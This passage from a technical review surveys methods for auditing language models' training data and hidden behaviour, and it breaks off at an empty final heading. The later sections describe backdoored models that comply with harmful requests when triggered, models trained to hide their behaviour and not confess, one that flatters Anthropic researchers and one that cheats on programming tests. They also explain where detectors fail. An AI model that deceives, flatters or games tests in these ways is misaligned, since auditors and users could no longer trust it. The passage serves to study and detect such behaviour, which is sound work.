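Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) showed in *LLM Dataset Inference* how this produces false accusations. They replaced WikiMIA's members with Wikipedia text that the Pythia models' developers had held out of training. A leading attack still separated this text from the newer pages, with an AUC of 0.7, although the models had trained on neither.

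Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, avoided systematic differences between members and non-members by using a version of each Pythia model saved partway through training. Members were examples used before that point and non-members were examples used after it, and the developers had shuffled the data before training. None of six attacks that work without trained reference models had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights.

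An auditor who has a reference model still needs comparable documents that were not used in training. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, most of the inserted text came from arXiv, and arXiv papers that the model was never trained on also became more probable. Those papers gained an average of 0.042 per token, more than the additional 0.023 from inserting a paper. Likewise, the medical chatbot might assign a clinic's letter a much higher probability than its base model does because the chatbot was trained on other clinics' letters.

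### Why a score is not proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* *On Your Data*, argue that nobody can establish the false-positive rate needed for an accusation against the developer of a large commercial model. The relevant rate is

FPR = Pr[the test flags x], for models trained on D without x

where D is the rest of the training data. To estimate it, an auditor would have to train the model again without x, probably many times. The auditor does not know D or the exact training procedure, and could rarely afford the computing.

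A false-positive rate measured on other documents can differ from the rate for x. Suppose half of all training runs without x would produce a model with low loss on x, but all of them would produce a model with high loss on every comparison document. A test that takes low loss as evidence of training would have a measured false-positive rate of zero, but its real rate for x would be one half.

A writer could test whether a model was trained on a published text by comparing it with unpublished drafts, but other web pages may repeat details from the published version. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random and might have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia and fan sites, but not on the books, would still find the text with "Harry Potter" more probable than the same text with "Leo Osborne". Rezaei and Liu (2022) point out in *On the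 Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that the attacks also often flag data that was not used in training but closely resembles data that was. A developer could use this in court to discredit an auditor's evidence.

Zhang and colleagues are right that a membership inference score can't prove a document was used in training, but it can still help an auditor decide which documents to ask the developer about. If the developer published everything needed to retrain the model, an auditor could estimate the score's false-positive rate, but could also just search the training data for the document.

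### Stronger evidence about one document

Zhang and colleagues accept a test on a marker string, or canary, that the owner chose at random before releasing the document. Suppose the clinic adds a random nine-digit number to a letter. The auditor computes the model's loss on that number and on the alternatives the clinic could have chosen, and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model did not train on the number, its rank is a matter of chance, so

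FPR ≤ k / N

where N is the number of possible strings and the auditor accuses the developer only if the real one is among the k lowest. The auditor can also use a random sample of alternatives. If the real number has the lowest loss in a group of 1,000, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 1,000. This does not require retraining, because the randomness comes from the clinic's choice. The auditor does have to choose the letter in advance, since a search through 1,000 letters would be expected to turn up one such result by luck.

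The string must also be meaningless, so that it does not influence other text online. A test with a low false-positive rate can still miss a document that was used in training, because the model may not have learned the string or the developer may have removed it. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes canaries designed to survive some rewriting and reports an AUC above 0.86 after full paraphrasing.

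Watermarking spreads a random pattern through the whole text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into two lists, and the owner's software uses words from one list slightly more often. A model trained on enough of this text will also use those words more often. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) watermarks a dataset by rewriting it, and can detect from a model's outputs alone whether the model was fine-tuned on that dataset.

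Long verbatim extraction is the only one of these methods that works for a document whose owner took no precautions. Zhang and colleagues estimate that its false-positive rate is at most about the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible outputs. If each token in a 50-token passage had just two plausible values, there would be about 10¹⁵ possible passages, and an auditor who tried 1,000 prompts would have roughly a one in a trillion chance of a false match. This assumes that the possible passages are about equally likely, which is far from true for a standard medical warning. A match also doesn't show where the developer found the text.

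### Testing a whole collection

A novelist or a hospital may care more about whether the developer trained on their collection than about any one page. Maini and colleagues' test for this, called dataset inference, compares documents the owner suspects were used with similar documents the owner never released. The auditor computes many membership scores for half of each set and fits a simple model to find which scores distinguish the two sets. The auditor then applies that model to the other halves and uses a t-test to check whether the average results differ by more than chance would explain.

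With 1,000 passages, the method detected that the Pythia models had been trained on every part of their dataset, the Pile, at a p-value below 0.1. When it compared two sets of text the models had not seen, the p-values were above 0.5. A threshold of 0.1 would be lenient for a legal accusation, since it allows a false alarm in up to one case in ten.

An auditor can test a collection more easily than a single document because averaging reduces noise. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the difference within a pair averaged 0.022, with a standard deviation of 0.031. For 13 pairs, the standard error is 0.031/√13, or about 0.009, so the average difference is about two and a half times the standard error. The table gives the number of pairs needed to detect real use 80 per cent of the time with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

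| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Published version from before the documents were added | 0.603 | 87 |
| Model trained on the developer's data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Nearly perfect reference | 0.767 | 13 |

An outside auditor will usually have something like the first row. For the medical chatbot, that would be the base model.

Averaging does not remove a mismatch between the two sets. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, none of which were in the model's training data, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9 per cent of the time. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that owners rarely have a matching held-out set, and proposes generating one. A clinic that shares records could prepare for a later test by withholding a random selection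 of letters.

### What the weights add

An auditor with the weights can compute the loss on any text, which the loss test, LiRA, dataset inference and canary rankings all need. Some commercial services also provide token probabilities, and Maini and colleagues suggest that a court-approved arbiter could obtain losses without receiving the weights. With the weights, the auditor can also rank a canary against thousands of alternatives without query limits, and can compute the exact probability that the model will generate a passage when testing for extraction. The weights add little to watermark tests such as TRACE, which need only outputs.

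With the architecture and base model, an auditor can also train reference models. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so the auditor could fine-tune the base model many times on similar conversations, with and without the disputed letter, and apply LiRA. The results would depend on how closely those conversations resembled the company's.

*ImpMIA* credits earlier work with finding that the most informative white-box measure is the size of an example's gradient, which training pushes towards zero for members. But text that the model predicts easily also has a small gradient, so this measure needs calibration too. *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) challenges an earlier proof that black-box access is enough for the best possible test. The proof assumed that the probability of ending up with particular weights depends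 only on their training loss. Suri and colleagues show that, for the usual training algorithm, this probability also depends on gradients and on how sharply the loss curves around the final weights. Their test, which uses both, beat earlier attacks in simple settings, but they did not show that it works on large language models.

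## Can the mixture and subject matter of the training data be estimated?

An auditor who has the base model can often tell what kind of data a fine-tuned model learned from, and can sometimes estimate the proportions of its sources. Estimates for pretraining data are usually rougher, because there is no earlier version to compare the model with. Both kinds of estimate combine weak evidence from many examples, so they can work even when membership inference on a single document fails.

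### Why the weight difference points towards the data

In plain gradient descent, a training step on example x changes the weights by −η g(x; θ), where g(x; θ) is the gradient of the loss on x and η is the size of the step. Adding up all the steps of fine-tuning gives the weight difference:

θ_f − θ₀ = −η Σ g(xₜ; θₜ)

Here θ₀ is the base model, θ_f is the fine-tuned model, and θₜ is the model at step t. The negative gradient of a real training example should therefore tend to point in roughly the same direction as the weight difference. An auditor can score any candidate text by how well the two agree, using a dot product:

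score(x) = −g(x; θ₀) · (θ_f − θ₀)

Suppose a model has two weights and fine-tuning changed them by (4, 2). At the base model's weights, a doctor's letter has the gradient (−3, 0) and a football report has the gradient (1, −1). The letter scores 3 × 4 + 0 × 2 = 12, and the report scores −1 × 4 + 1 × 2 = −2. Training on the letter would have moved the base model towards the fine-tuned one, and training on the report would have moved it slightly away, so the letter is more like the fine-tuning data.

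Morris, Yin and colleagues leave the minus sign out of the formula for their method, SELECT. Taken literally, the formula would score the letter −12 and the football report 2, and would select the report.

As with membership scores, a high score may only mean that the company used similar letters from other clinics.

### SELECT: finding substitute data

SELECT searches a large public collection of text for a small subset that could stand in for the fine-tuning data. First, the fine-tuned model labels every passage, because the gradient depends on the label as well as the text and the auditor has no real labels. If the model sorts news into four topics, it assigns one of them to every passage, even if none fits well.

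Gradients change as training proceeds, but the auditor has no weights from the middle of fine-tuning. SELECT makes substitutes by mixing the base and fine-tuned weights in different proportions. It computes each passage's gradient at these interpolated checkpoints, using only the model's last layer to save computation. It then compresses each gradient to 4,096 numbers with a random projection that roughly preserves dot products.

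Finally, SELECT picks passages one at a time, so that their combined gradient points along the weight difference. Taking the passages with the highest individual scores would produce many near-duplicates. In the two-weight example, suppose the collection also contains a second letter with the gradient (−3, 0) and a prescription with the gradient (0, −2). The two letters have the highest scores, but together they push the weights towards (6, 0), which leaves the second weight unchanged. A letter and the prescription push towards (3, 2), which is much closer in direction to the weight difference, (4, 2). The cosine with the weight difference, which is 1 when the directions are identical, is 0.89 for the two letters and 0.99 for the mixed pair.

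The method works only if it compares directions. But the paper's formula adds up dot products, and that sum is always largest for the passages with the highest individual scores.

Morris and colleagues tested SELECT by fine-tuning the base model again on 1,000 selected passages, whereas the original models were trained on 10,000 real examples. AG News contains news articles on four topics, DBPedia contains factual articles in 14 classes, and IMDB contains positive and negative film reviews. The Llama model was trained to predict web text, so its measure is perplexity, where lower is better.

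| Task | Random passages | SELECT | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, accuracy | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia, accuracy | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB, accuracy | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |

On AG News, taking the passages with the highest individual scores gave 48 per cent accuracy, worse than choosing at random. On Llama, a much simpler method, choosing the passages with the lowest perplexity, came close to SELECT, which makes SELECT's results there less impressive. The simpler method gave 2.76 on the 3-billion-weight model and 2.63 on a 1-billion-weight model, where SELECT gave 2.61.

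The selected passages were hardly more similar to the real data than random ones were. Morris and colleagues measured the distance between the embeddings of the two datasets. On AG News, SELECT reduced this distance from 1.11 to 1.07, while using real training examples instead reduced it to 0.685. SELECT closed nearly two-thirds of the gap in accuracy but only about a tenth of the gap in distance. For the Llama models, the distance barely changed, from 1.331 to 1.329, perhaps because the public collection already resembled the real data. SELECT mainly achieved functional recovery, meaning that it found data that teaches much the same skill.

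The choice of collection also matters. Substitutes for DBPedia chosen from Wikipedia passages gave 59.4 per cent accuracy, about as good as those chosen from a collection drawn from DBPedia itself, while substitutes chosen from Rotten Tomatoes film reviews gave 11.3 per cent. For the medical chatbot, an auditor would do better to search a health forum than a news archive. When the collection included some of the real fine-tuning data, SELECT's results improved as that share grew, so finding leaked data may help. Knowing the exact training algorithm seems less important, since SELECT beat random selection with every combination of the three optimisers tested.

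### WARP: estimating proportions

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of score to estimate how much of the fine-tuning data came from each domain. The auditor lists the possible domains and collects labelled samples from each. WARP makes 15 interpolated checkpoints and, at each one, scores every sample by how strongly its negative gradient points towards the fine-tuned model. It then rescales the scores and averages them within each domain, producing a table with one row per domain and one column per checkpoint.

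The simpler version of WARP averages each row and converts the averages into proportions with a fixed formula. The stronger version trains a small neural network to do the conversion. To create training examples for the network, the auditor must fine-tune the base model many more times on mixtures with known proportions.

The researchers tested WARP on two small language models, BERT and GPT-2, using four datasets and treating each class in a dataset as a domain. For each model and dataset, they made 40 fine-tuned models from different mixtures of 5,000 examples. The stronger version of WARP learned from 32 of these models at a time and predicted the mixtures of the other eight. The table gives the average error in each domain's share, so 0.046 means 4.6 percentage points.

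| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Counting likely members in each domain | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP, fixed formula | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP, trained network | 0.046 | 0.104 |

On BERT, the fixed formula did worse than counting the samples whose loss had fallen enough to suggest membership, although Huang, Goyal and colleagues write that it beats all the baselines. The comparison somewhat favors counting, because the researchers chose the threshold that detected members most accurately, which an auditor could not do without knowing the members. Counting also beat both versions of WARP on the dataset with the most classes, a set of questions on ten topics. On that dataset, the best WARP result on GPT-2 was 0.063, hardly better than the 0.069 from guessing equal shares.

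The interpolated checkpoints worked better than real ones saved during fine-tuning. With the trained network, real checkpoints gave an average error of 0.074 on BERT. The researchers think this is because real training follows a noisy path, while interpolation gives a smooth one.

To use WARP on the medical chatbot, an auditor would need the base model, samples from the suspected sources and a complete list of sources. If the list included hospital chats, exam questions and forum posts but left out insurance claims that the company had also used, WARP would still divide 100 per cent of the training mixture among those three. The auditor would get a plausible estimate with no sign that a source was missing.

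### Recognising a dataset from its effect on the weights

Other methods look for general patterns in the weights. In early work on property inference, which tries to estimate facts about a dataset as a whole, researchers trained classifiers on data with different proportions of some group, then trained a second model to predict the proportion from the classifiers' weights. More recently, *Extracting information from fine-tuned weights* reported that the weights of fine-tuned language models contain information about their fine-tuning sets. It also notes that comparing models by their weights is difficult because different sets of weights can define exactly the same function. In *Dataset Size Recovery from Fine-Tuned Model Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues study how to estimate the number of examples a model was fine-tuned on.

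*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) compared how well weights, activations and generated text reveal the subject of the training data. Rane trained 36 LoRA adapters for a small Qwen model on 18 public datasets about medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing. An adapter contains the weight difference, so the test did not need to subtract the base model. A classifier then predicted the subject of adapters whose datasets it had never seen. It was right 42 per cent of the time from weights, 61 per cent from activations and 64 per cent from generated text, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The result for weights may be no better than guessing, because its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 19 to 64 per cent after adjusting for each dataset having produced two adapters.

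Rane had predicted that the weights would be the most informative. But the classifier used only summaries of them, such as how much each layer had changed. These summaries omit the direction of the change, which SELECT and WARP rely on. The poor result may therefore be due more to the summaries than to the weights.

The classifier predicted much better from the weights when it had been trained on other adapters from the same dataset. It then identified the dataset correctly every time, even when the adapters had been trained on separately drawn samples of it. An auditor with a list of suspected datasets could train an adapter on each and look for the best match, but would have to copy the company's training method closely. When Rane tested the classifier on larger adapters than those it had been trained on, it labelled all five of the largest ones "medical", although only one was.

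Auditors might also ask a language model to interpret the weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a correct guess about the dataset may come from the language model's prior knowledge of public datasets. An auditor could check for this by asking for the same guess without supplying the weights.

### Estimates from a model's outputs

An auditor can also estimate the make-up of a dataset from the text a model generates. Huang, Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 on patient–doctor conversations in which 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the patients were women. When fine-tuning covered the whole conversation, their estimates of the proportion of women were off by an average of only 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points.

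When fine-tuning covered only the doctor's replies, the average error rose to between 6 and 24 points and was largest when the true share of women was 30 per cent. Before fine-tuning, 63 per cent of the patients the model generated were already women, and training on replies did little to change that. A method that used extra models trained on known proportions reduced the errors to between 7 and 11 points. It identified which words, such as "female" or "ovaries", became more common as the share of women rose.

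Developers can interfere with these estimates. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026), a later paper by the same group, describes further training that shifts a model's outputs towards a ratio the developer chooses, without changing the original dataset. An auditor who relied on outputs could then measure the chosen ratio instead of the one in the original dataset.

For pretraining data, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, start by training a classifier to recognise text from a fixed list of domains, such as web pages, books and code. They measure how often it confuses each domain with the others, then give the audited model neutral prompts and classify the text it writes. If π is the true mixture of that text and C is the table of confusions, the average classification p should be

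p = Cᵀπ

LLMSurgeon estimates the mixture by classifying the model's outputs by domain and correcting for the classifier's error rates. Suppose the only domains are web text and code, and the classifier correctly labels 90 per cent of web text but mistakes 20 per cent of code for web text. If it labels 55 per cent of the outputs as web text, then 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.55, where π is the true share of web text, so π is 50 per cent. The method assumes that the code a model writes resembles the code it was trained on, and that neutral prompts lead the model to produce each domain in about the same proportion as in the training data.

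Luo, Cui and colleagues score an estimate by its overlap with the true mixture, where 100 per cent is a perfect match. Across six domains, LLMSurgeon scored between 79 and 95 per cent on four models in its main test. These scores should be compared with a baseline, because web pages make up most of the data. A guess that all the data came from the web would score the web's true share.

| Model | Score for guessing "all web" | LLMSurgeon's score |
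|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 81.6% | 95.1% |
| OLMo 1B | 81.1% | 94.5% |
| Amber 13B | 68.5% | 78.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 95.5% | 89.2% |
| OLMo 3 | 76.9% | 86.4% |

LLMSurgeon usually beat this guess, but not on OLMo 2. It was also unreliable for smaller sources, which may be the ones an auditor cares about most. Books made up 12.6 per cent of OLMo 3's data, but LLMSurgeon estimated 3.4 per cent. It put Wikipedia at 8.3 per cent when the true share was 0.04 per cent.

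Scores fell to between 62 and 66 per cent with 17 domains, and to 30 per cent with 87 programming languages. In the test on programming languages, the method estimated Java's share of the data as zero when it was 13 per cent, and Python's as 27 per cent when it was 9 per cent. Prompts about coding also reduced the score for OLMo 1B from 94 to 23 per cent.

LLMSurgeon may be more useful for detecting a large amount of one distinctive kind of text. Luo, Cui and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 models they had trained on data containing 5, 10 or 20 per cent toxic text, and its estimates were 7.9, 12.0 and 22.7 per cent. Such estimates could help an auditor decide which models to test more thoroughly.

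### Evidence from the tokenizer

A model's tokenizer is a separate source of evidence, because developers also build it from a body of text. The usual procedure, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes, merges the most common neighbouring pair in the text into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is large enough. The tokenizer file lists the merges in order, so it shows which pair was the most common at each step.

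Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, turn this list into a set of inequalities. Let αᵢ be the unknown share of category i, and let cᵢ(p) be how often pair p occurs in a sample of that category after the earlier merges. If the tokenizer merged pair m next, then for every other pair p:

Σ αᵢ cᵢ(m) ≥ Σ αᵢ cᵢ(p)

In a made-up example, "th" occurs 10 times per thousand characters in English and twice in Python code, while "()" never occurs in English and occurs 12 times in Python. If the tokenizer merged "()" before "th", then "()" was at least as common as "th" in its training text. If Python's share of that text is α, then 12α ≥ 10(1 − α) + 2α, so at least half the text was Python. Thousands of merges narrow the range much further. Samples never match the real text exactly, so the method looks for the shares that violate the inequalities least.

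The typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for tokenizers trained for the test on random mixtures of five languages. It was about 1.3 points for mixtures of five kinds of English text, which share most of their vocabulary. Accuracy dropped considerably when the samples came from a different kind of text than the tokenizer's data, such as Wikipedia instead of general web pages.

Many companies that keep their weights closed still publish their tokenizers so that customers can calculate costs. Hayase and colleagues estimated that 39 per cent of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, compared with 3 per cent for GPT-3.5's. They also estimated that code made up about 63 per cent of the training text for GPT-3.5's tokenizer and 57 per cent for the early Claude models' tokenizer.

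These figures describe the tokenizer's training text, which may differ from the model's. For the first Llama model, Hayase and colleagues estimated that 23 per cent of the tokenizer's text was books, while Meta reported 4.5 per cent for the model's pretraining data. The researchers suspect Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture. Developers also reuse tokenizers. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's, so those merges are evidence about OpenAI's data rather than Meta's. The medical chatbot would probably use its base model's tokenizer, which would reveal nothing about the patients' conversations.

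A later paper, *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025), uses tokenizers to test whether a particular dataset was in the training text. Its example is "davidjl", part of a Reddit user's name, which is a single token in OpenAI's tokenizers. Such a rare string becomes a token only if it appears often enough in the training text. Tokenizers also take little compute to train, so an auditor can build many for comparison, with and without the suspected dataset. Tong and colleagues tested this on collections of pages from individual websites and reached an AUC of 0.771 for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens.

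*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) raised the AUC to 0.875 by measuring how much of a site's text falls on rare tokens. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the test identified 36.8 per cent of the sites used in training. Larger vocabularies leak more because they include more rare strings. With a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens, the AUC was only 0.750. Both tests assume that the auditor can sample text much like the developer's and knows how the developer trained the tokenizer.

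### From small experiments to frontier models

Tokenizer methods are as easy to apply to the largest models as to small ones, but the other methods are harder to scale up.

SELECT and WARP need the weights from which training started, which an auditor of a pretrained model usually lacks. Even with the initial random weights, a few interpolated checkpoints would probably be a poor approximation of training on trillions of tokens. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) tried to estimate the pretraining mixture of a very small model by comparing the probabilities it gave to different kinds of text with those from a randomly initialised model. Under these favourable conditions, the estimate was modestly better than assuming the standard proportions of the Pile, a public dataset. It scored 0.561, compared with 0.717, on a measure where zero is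 a perfect match.

LLMSurgeon does not need a starting point, and it worked about as well on a Llama model with 65 billion weights as on one with 7 billion. But its main tests used models with published mixtures. LLMSurgeon also acknowledges that later training to make a model a better assistant can change what it writes, so an auditor would do better to test the base model if the developer has released it. Commercial developers also draw on many overlapping sources, which LLMSurgeon has trouble telling apart. Its score for LLaMA-1 7B fell from 95 to 42 per cent when it had to separate Common Crawl, a large web archive, from C4, a filtered version of the same archive.

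Fine-tuning data is a more promising target, because developers often release both the base model and the fine-tuned one. However, the experiments used short, narrow fine-tuning, which may leave unusually clear traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied such traces in activations, and a post about that research cautions that narrowly fine-tuned models may not be realistic stand-ins for more broadly trained models.

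A commercial model may go through further pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the weight difference combines the effects of all three. Huang, Goyal and colleagues leave open whether interpolation still works in that case. Morris and colleagues suggest that an auditor could compare DeepSeek-R1 with its base model. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, while the largest model they tested SELECT on has 3 billion.

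## Can hidden behaviour be found without the training data?

An auditor who has the base model can often work out what narrow fine-tuning taught a model, including behaviour that questioning the model does not reveal. Behaviour that appears only with an unknown trigger is much harder to find. One scanner has recovered simple triggers without a base model, but mostly from models the scanner's developers had poisoned heavily. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors could escape any practical test.

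Suppose the medical chatbot favours one company's drugs. An auditor who asks enough questions about treatment may notice if it does so in every conversation. But if it does so only when a message contains a certain phrase, the auditor could ask thousands of questions and see nothing wrong. The auditor also does not have the training conversations, which might pair the phrase with the company's drugs.

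### Directions in the weight difference

The weight difference contains everything that fine-tuning changed, but it is a list of billions of numbers. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, reduce it to a much shorter list of directions. Much of a language model consists of tables of weights. Each table W multiplies a list of activations a, so if fine-tuning changes the table by ΔW, it changes the output by ΔW·a. Singular value decomposition splits ΔW into a sum of simple parts:

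ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern of activations, v, by adding a multiple of one direction, u, to the output. The number σ sets the strength of the response, and the strongest part comes first.

Suppose a table has two inputs and two outputs, and fine-tuning changes its first row by (3, −0.08) and its second by (4, 0.06). Singular value decomposition splits this change into two parts. The first has σ = 5, v = (1, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8), and the second has σ = 0.1, so nearly all of the change is a new response to the first input. The auditor learns this without any training examples, but does not yet know what kind of text makes the first input large.

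To look for hidden behaviour, Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 strongest directions from each of two tables in every layer and run ordinary conversations through the model. For each direction, they record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the model's activations. They flag a new input if any token's similarity falls outside the recorded range, then widen the range to include that value.

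False alarms become rarer as the range widens. If n ordinary conversations arrive in random order, the chance that the latest one sets a new high or low for a given direction is at most 2/n. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls to 1 per cent after 256,000 conversations.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model, which complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. In eight of the nine, the method flagged at least 93 per cent of the triggered conversations, and false-positive rates were below 1 per cent throughout. In the ninth it flagged only 67 per cent, although the paper's summary gives a range of 93 to 100 per cent for all nine. They attribute the lower rate to that model's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary conversations.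 They got a much better result with different trigger words.

The method can detect a backdoor only when an input contains the trigger, as Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge. A hospital that had deployed the medical chatbot might catch the secret phrase the first time someone used it, but an auditor who tested the chatbot with ordinary questions before deployment would get no warning.

The directions can still help an auditor who does not know what to look for. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models, collected the ten that scored highest and the ten that scored lowest on each direction, and had a language model describe what those conversations had in common. The descriptions mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen 2.5, one in OLMo and two in Llama 3.1. The researchers then gave each model 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used emoji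 in 50 per cent of its responses, OLMo in 26 per cent and Llama in 6 per cent.

All three models also had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, and only about 0.1 per cent of the examples concerned Midjourney. Political content made up 1.7 to 3.7 per cent of the same data but produced no direction. The directions reflect what changed the model's behaviour, so an auditor should not read them as a breakdown of the dataset.

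### Activation differences on unrelated text

Minder and colleagues compare activations instead of weights. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, runs the base model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 random passages from the web that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions j, it computes

δⱼ = average of [hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(base)]

where hⱼ is the list of activations at that position in the model's middle layer. The effects of individual passages largely cancel out, which leaves whatever fine-tuning adds regardless of the text.

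One way to interpret δ is to turn it into tokens. The researchers give the model a prompt in which each token in a series is repeated, which leads the model to repeat whatever comes next. They then insert δ as the next item, and the model's most probable next tokens indicate what δ represents. For a model that had learned from risky financial advice, these tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Across the test models, between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning.

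The other way is to add a multiple of δ to the activations while the model writes, which exaggerates the effect of fine-tuning. When the researchers did this to a model trained to like cats and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about a "cozy cat coffee". The model had learned to like cats through subliminal learning, from lists of numbers that did not mention them, but the preference was still detectable in its activations.

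Minder and colleagues tested 33 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from made-up documents, six had been trained on harmful advice, six played a guessing game with a secret word, and the last was the model with a preference for cats. A language model acted as the auditor and tried to identify the purpose of each model's fine-tuning. Each question in the table is a prompt that the auditor could send to both the base model and the fine-tuned one.

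| What the auditor had | Identified the broad purpose | Identified most details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| 50 questions only | 39% | 1% |

The auditor does not need the version of the model from immediately before the fine-tuning. In tests with five false facts, comparing the fine-tuned chat models with the original base models worked about as well as comparing them with the chat models before fine-tuning.

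Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by always leaning towards baking, even on unrelated text. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations that lay along δ with the base model's values. This made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, and made two of the three better at predicting ordinary web text.

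More varied training data should therefore weaken the traces, and it did. The researchers mixed web text into a set of 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Adding one web passage for every ten documents reduced the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the auditor's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the broad subject. One of the three models also learned the false facts less well from mixed data, which may explain part of why its traces were weaker, but this mattered much less for the other two. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace.

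For the medical chatbot, this method would probably reveal that the company had trained it on medical conversations, which the auditor already knows. A preference for one company's drugs would be harder to see if it came from a few hundred conversations out of 50,000. A preference that appeared only after a trigger phrase might not show up at all, since random web text would be unlikely to contain the phrase.

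A comparison with the base model can work well when the auditor is looking for one specific change. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) tests whether a model's ability to refuse harmful requests has been removed. It combines a measure of how far apart the activations for harmful and harmless requests remain, relative to the base model, with a measure of how much of the weight difference lies in its strongest singular direction. The test caught 53 of 57 altered models and wrongly flagged about 14 per cent of 37 models with harmless changes. The test is only as reliable as the auditor's copy of the base model, so Hurtado recommends using a copy that the original publisher has vouched for.

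### Are white-box tools better than prompting?

The prompting-only auditor in Minder and colleagues' experiment did badly, but prompting did better in a larger comparison. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or skepticism about laws to regulate AI. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

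The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
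| Continue plain text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Write the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continue a reply whose opening is supplied, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steer the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The first three tools in the table need no access to activations, and each used a helper model to generate a wide range of prompts. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the auditor used them poorly. In two-thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the auditor never tried it.

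The effect of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the suspect models. Among models with the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for document-trained models and made almost no difference for conversation-trained ones. For models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they did not have, which sent the auditor after false leads.

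None of AuditBench's white-box tools compared the suspect model with its base model, so its results do not contradict those of Minder and colleagues. AuditBench's document-trained models would be a good test for the Activation Difference Lens. The results were also poor partly because the auditor did not follow up on useful evidence from the tools. One tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into features that people can interpret. When a suspect model had learned to cheat on programming tests, the tool reported a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

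The most useful prompting tools also require control of the model's raw input. Anyone with the weights has this control, but a commercial chat service may not offer it. In one hidden behaviour, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely found this through chat alone, and no white-box tool helped. But when the auditor had the model write users' messages, much as Barbero and colleagues did to extract fine-tuning data, the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor followed this up and identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 audits of the models with the weaker training against confession.

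The models that were hardest to audit had been trained on example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. The average success rate on these was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Real models might be harder still. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning may make their test models easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour develops more gradually.

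### Scanning without a base model

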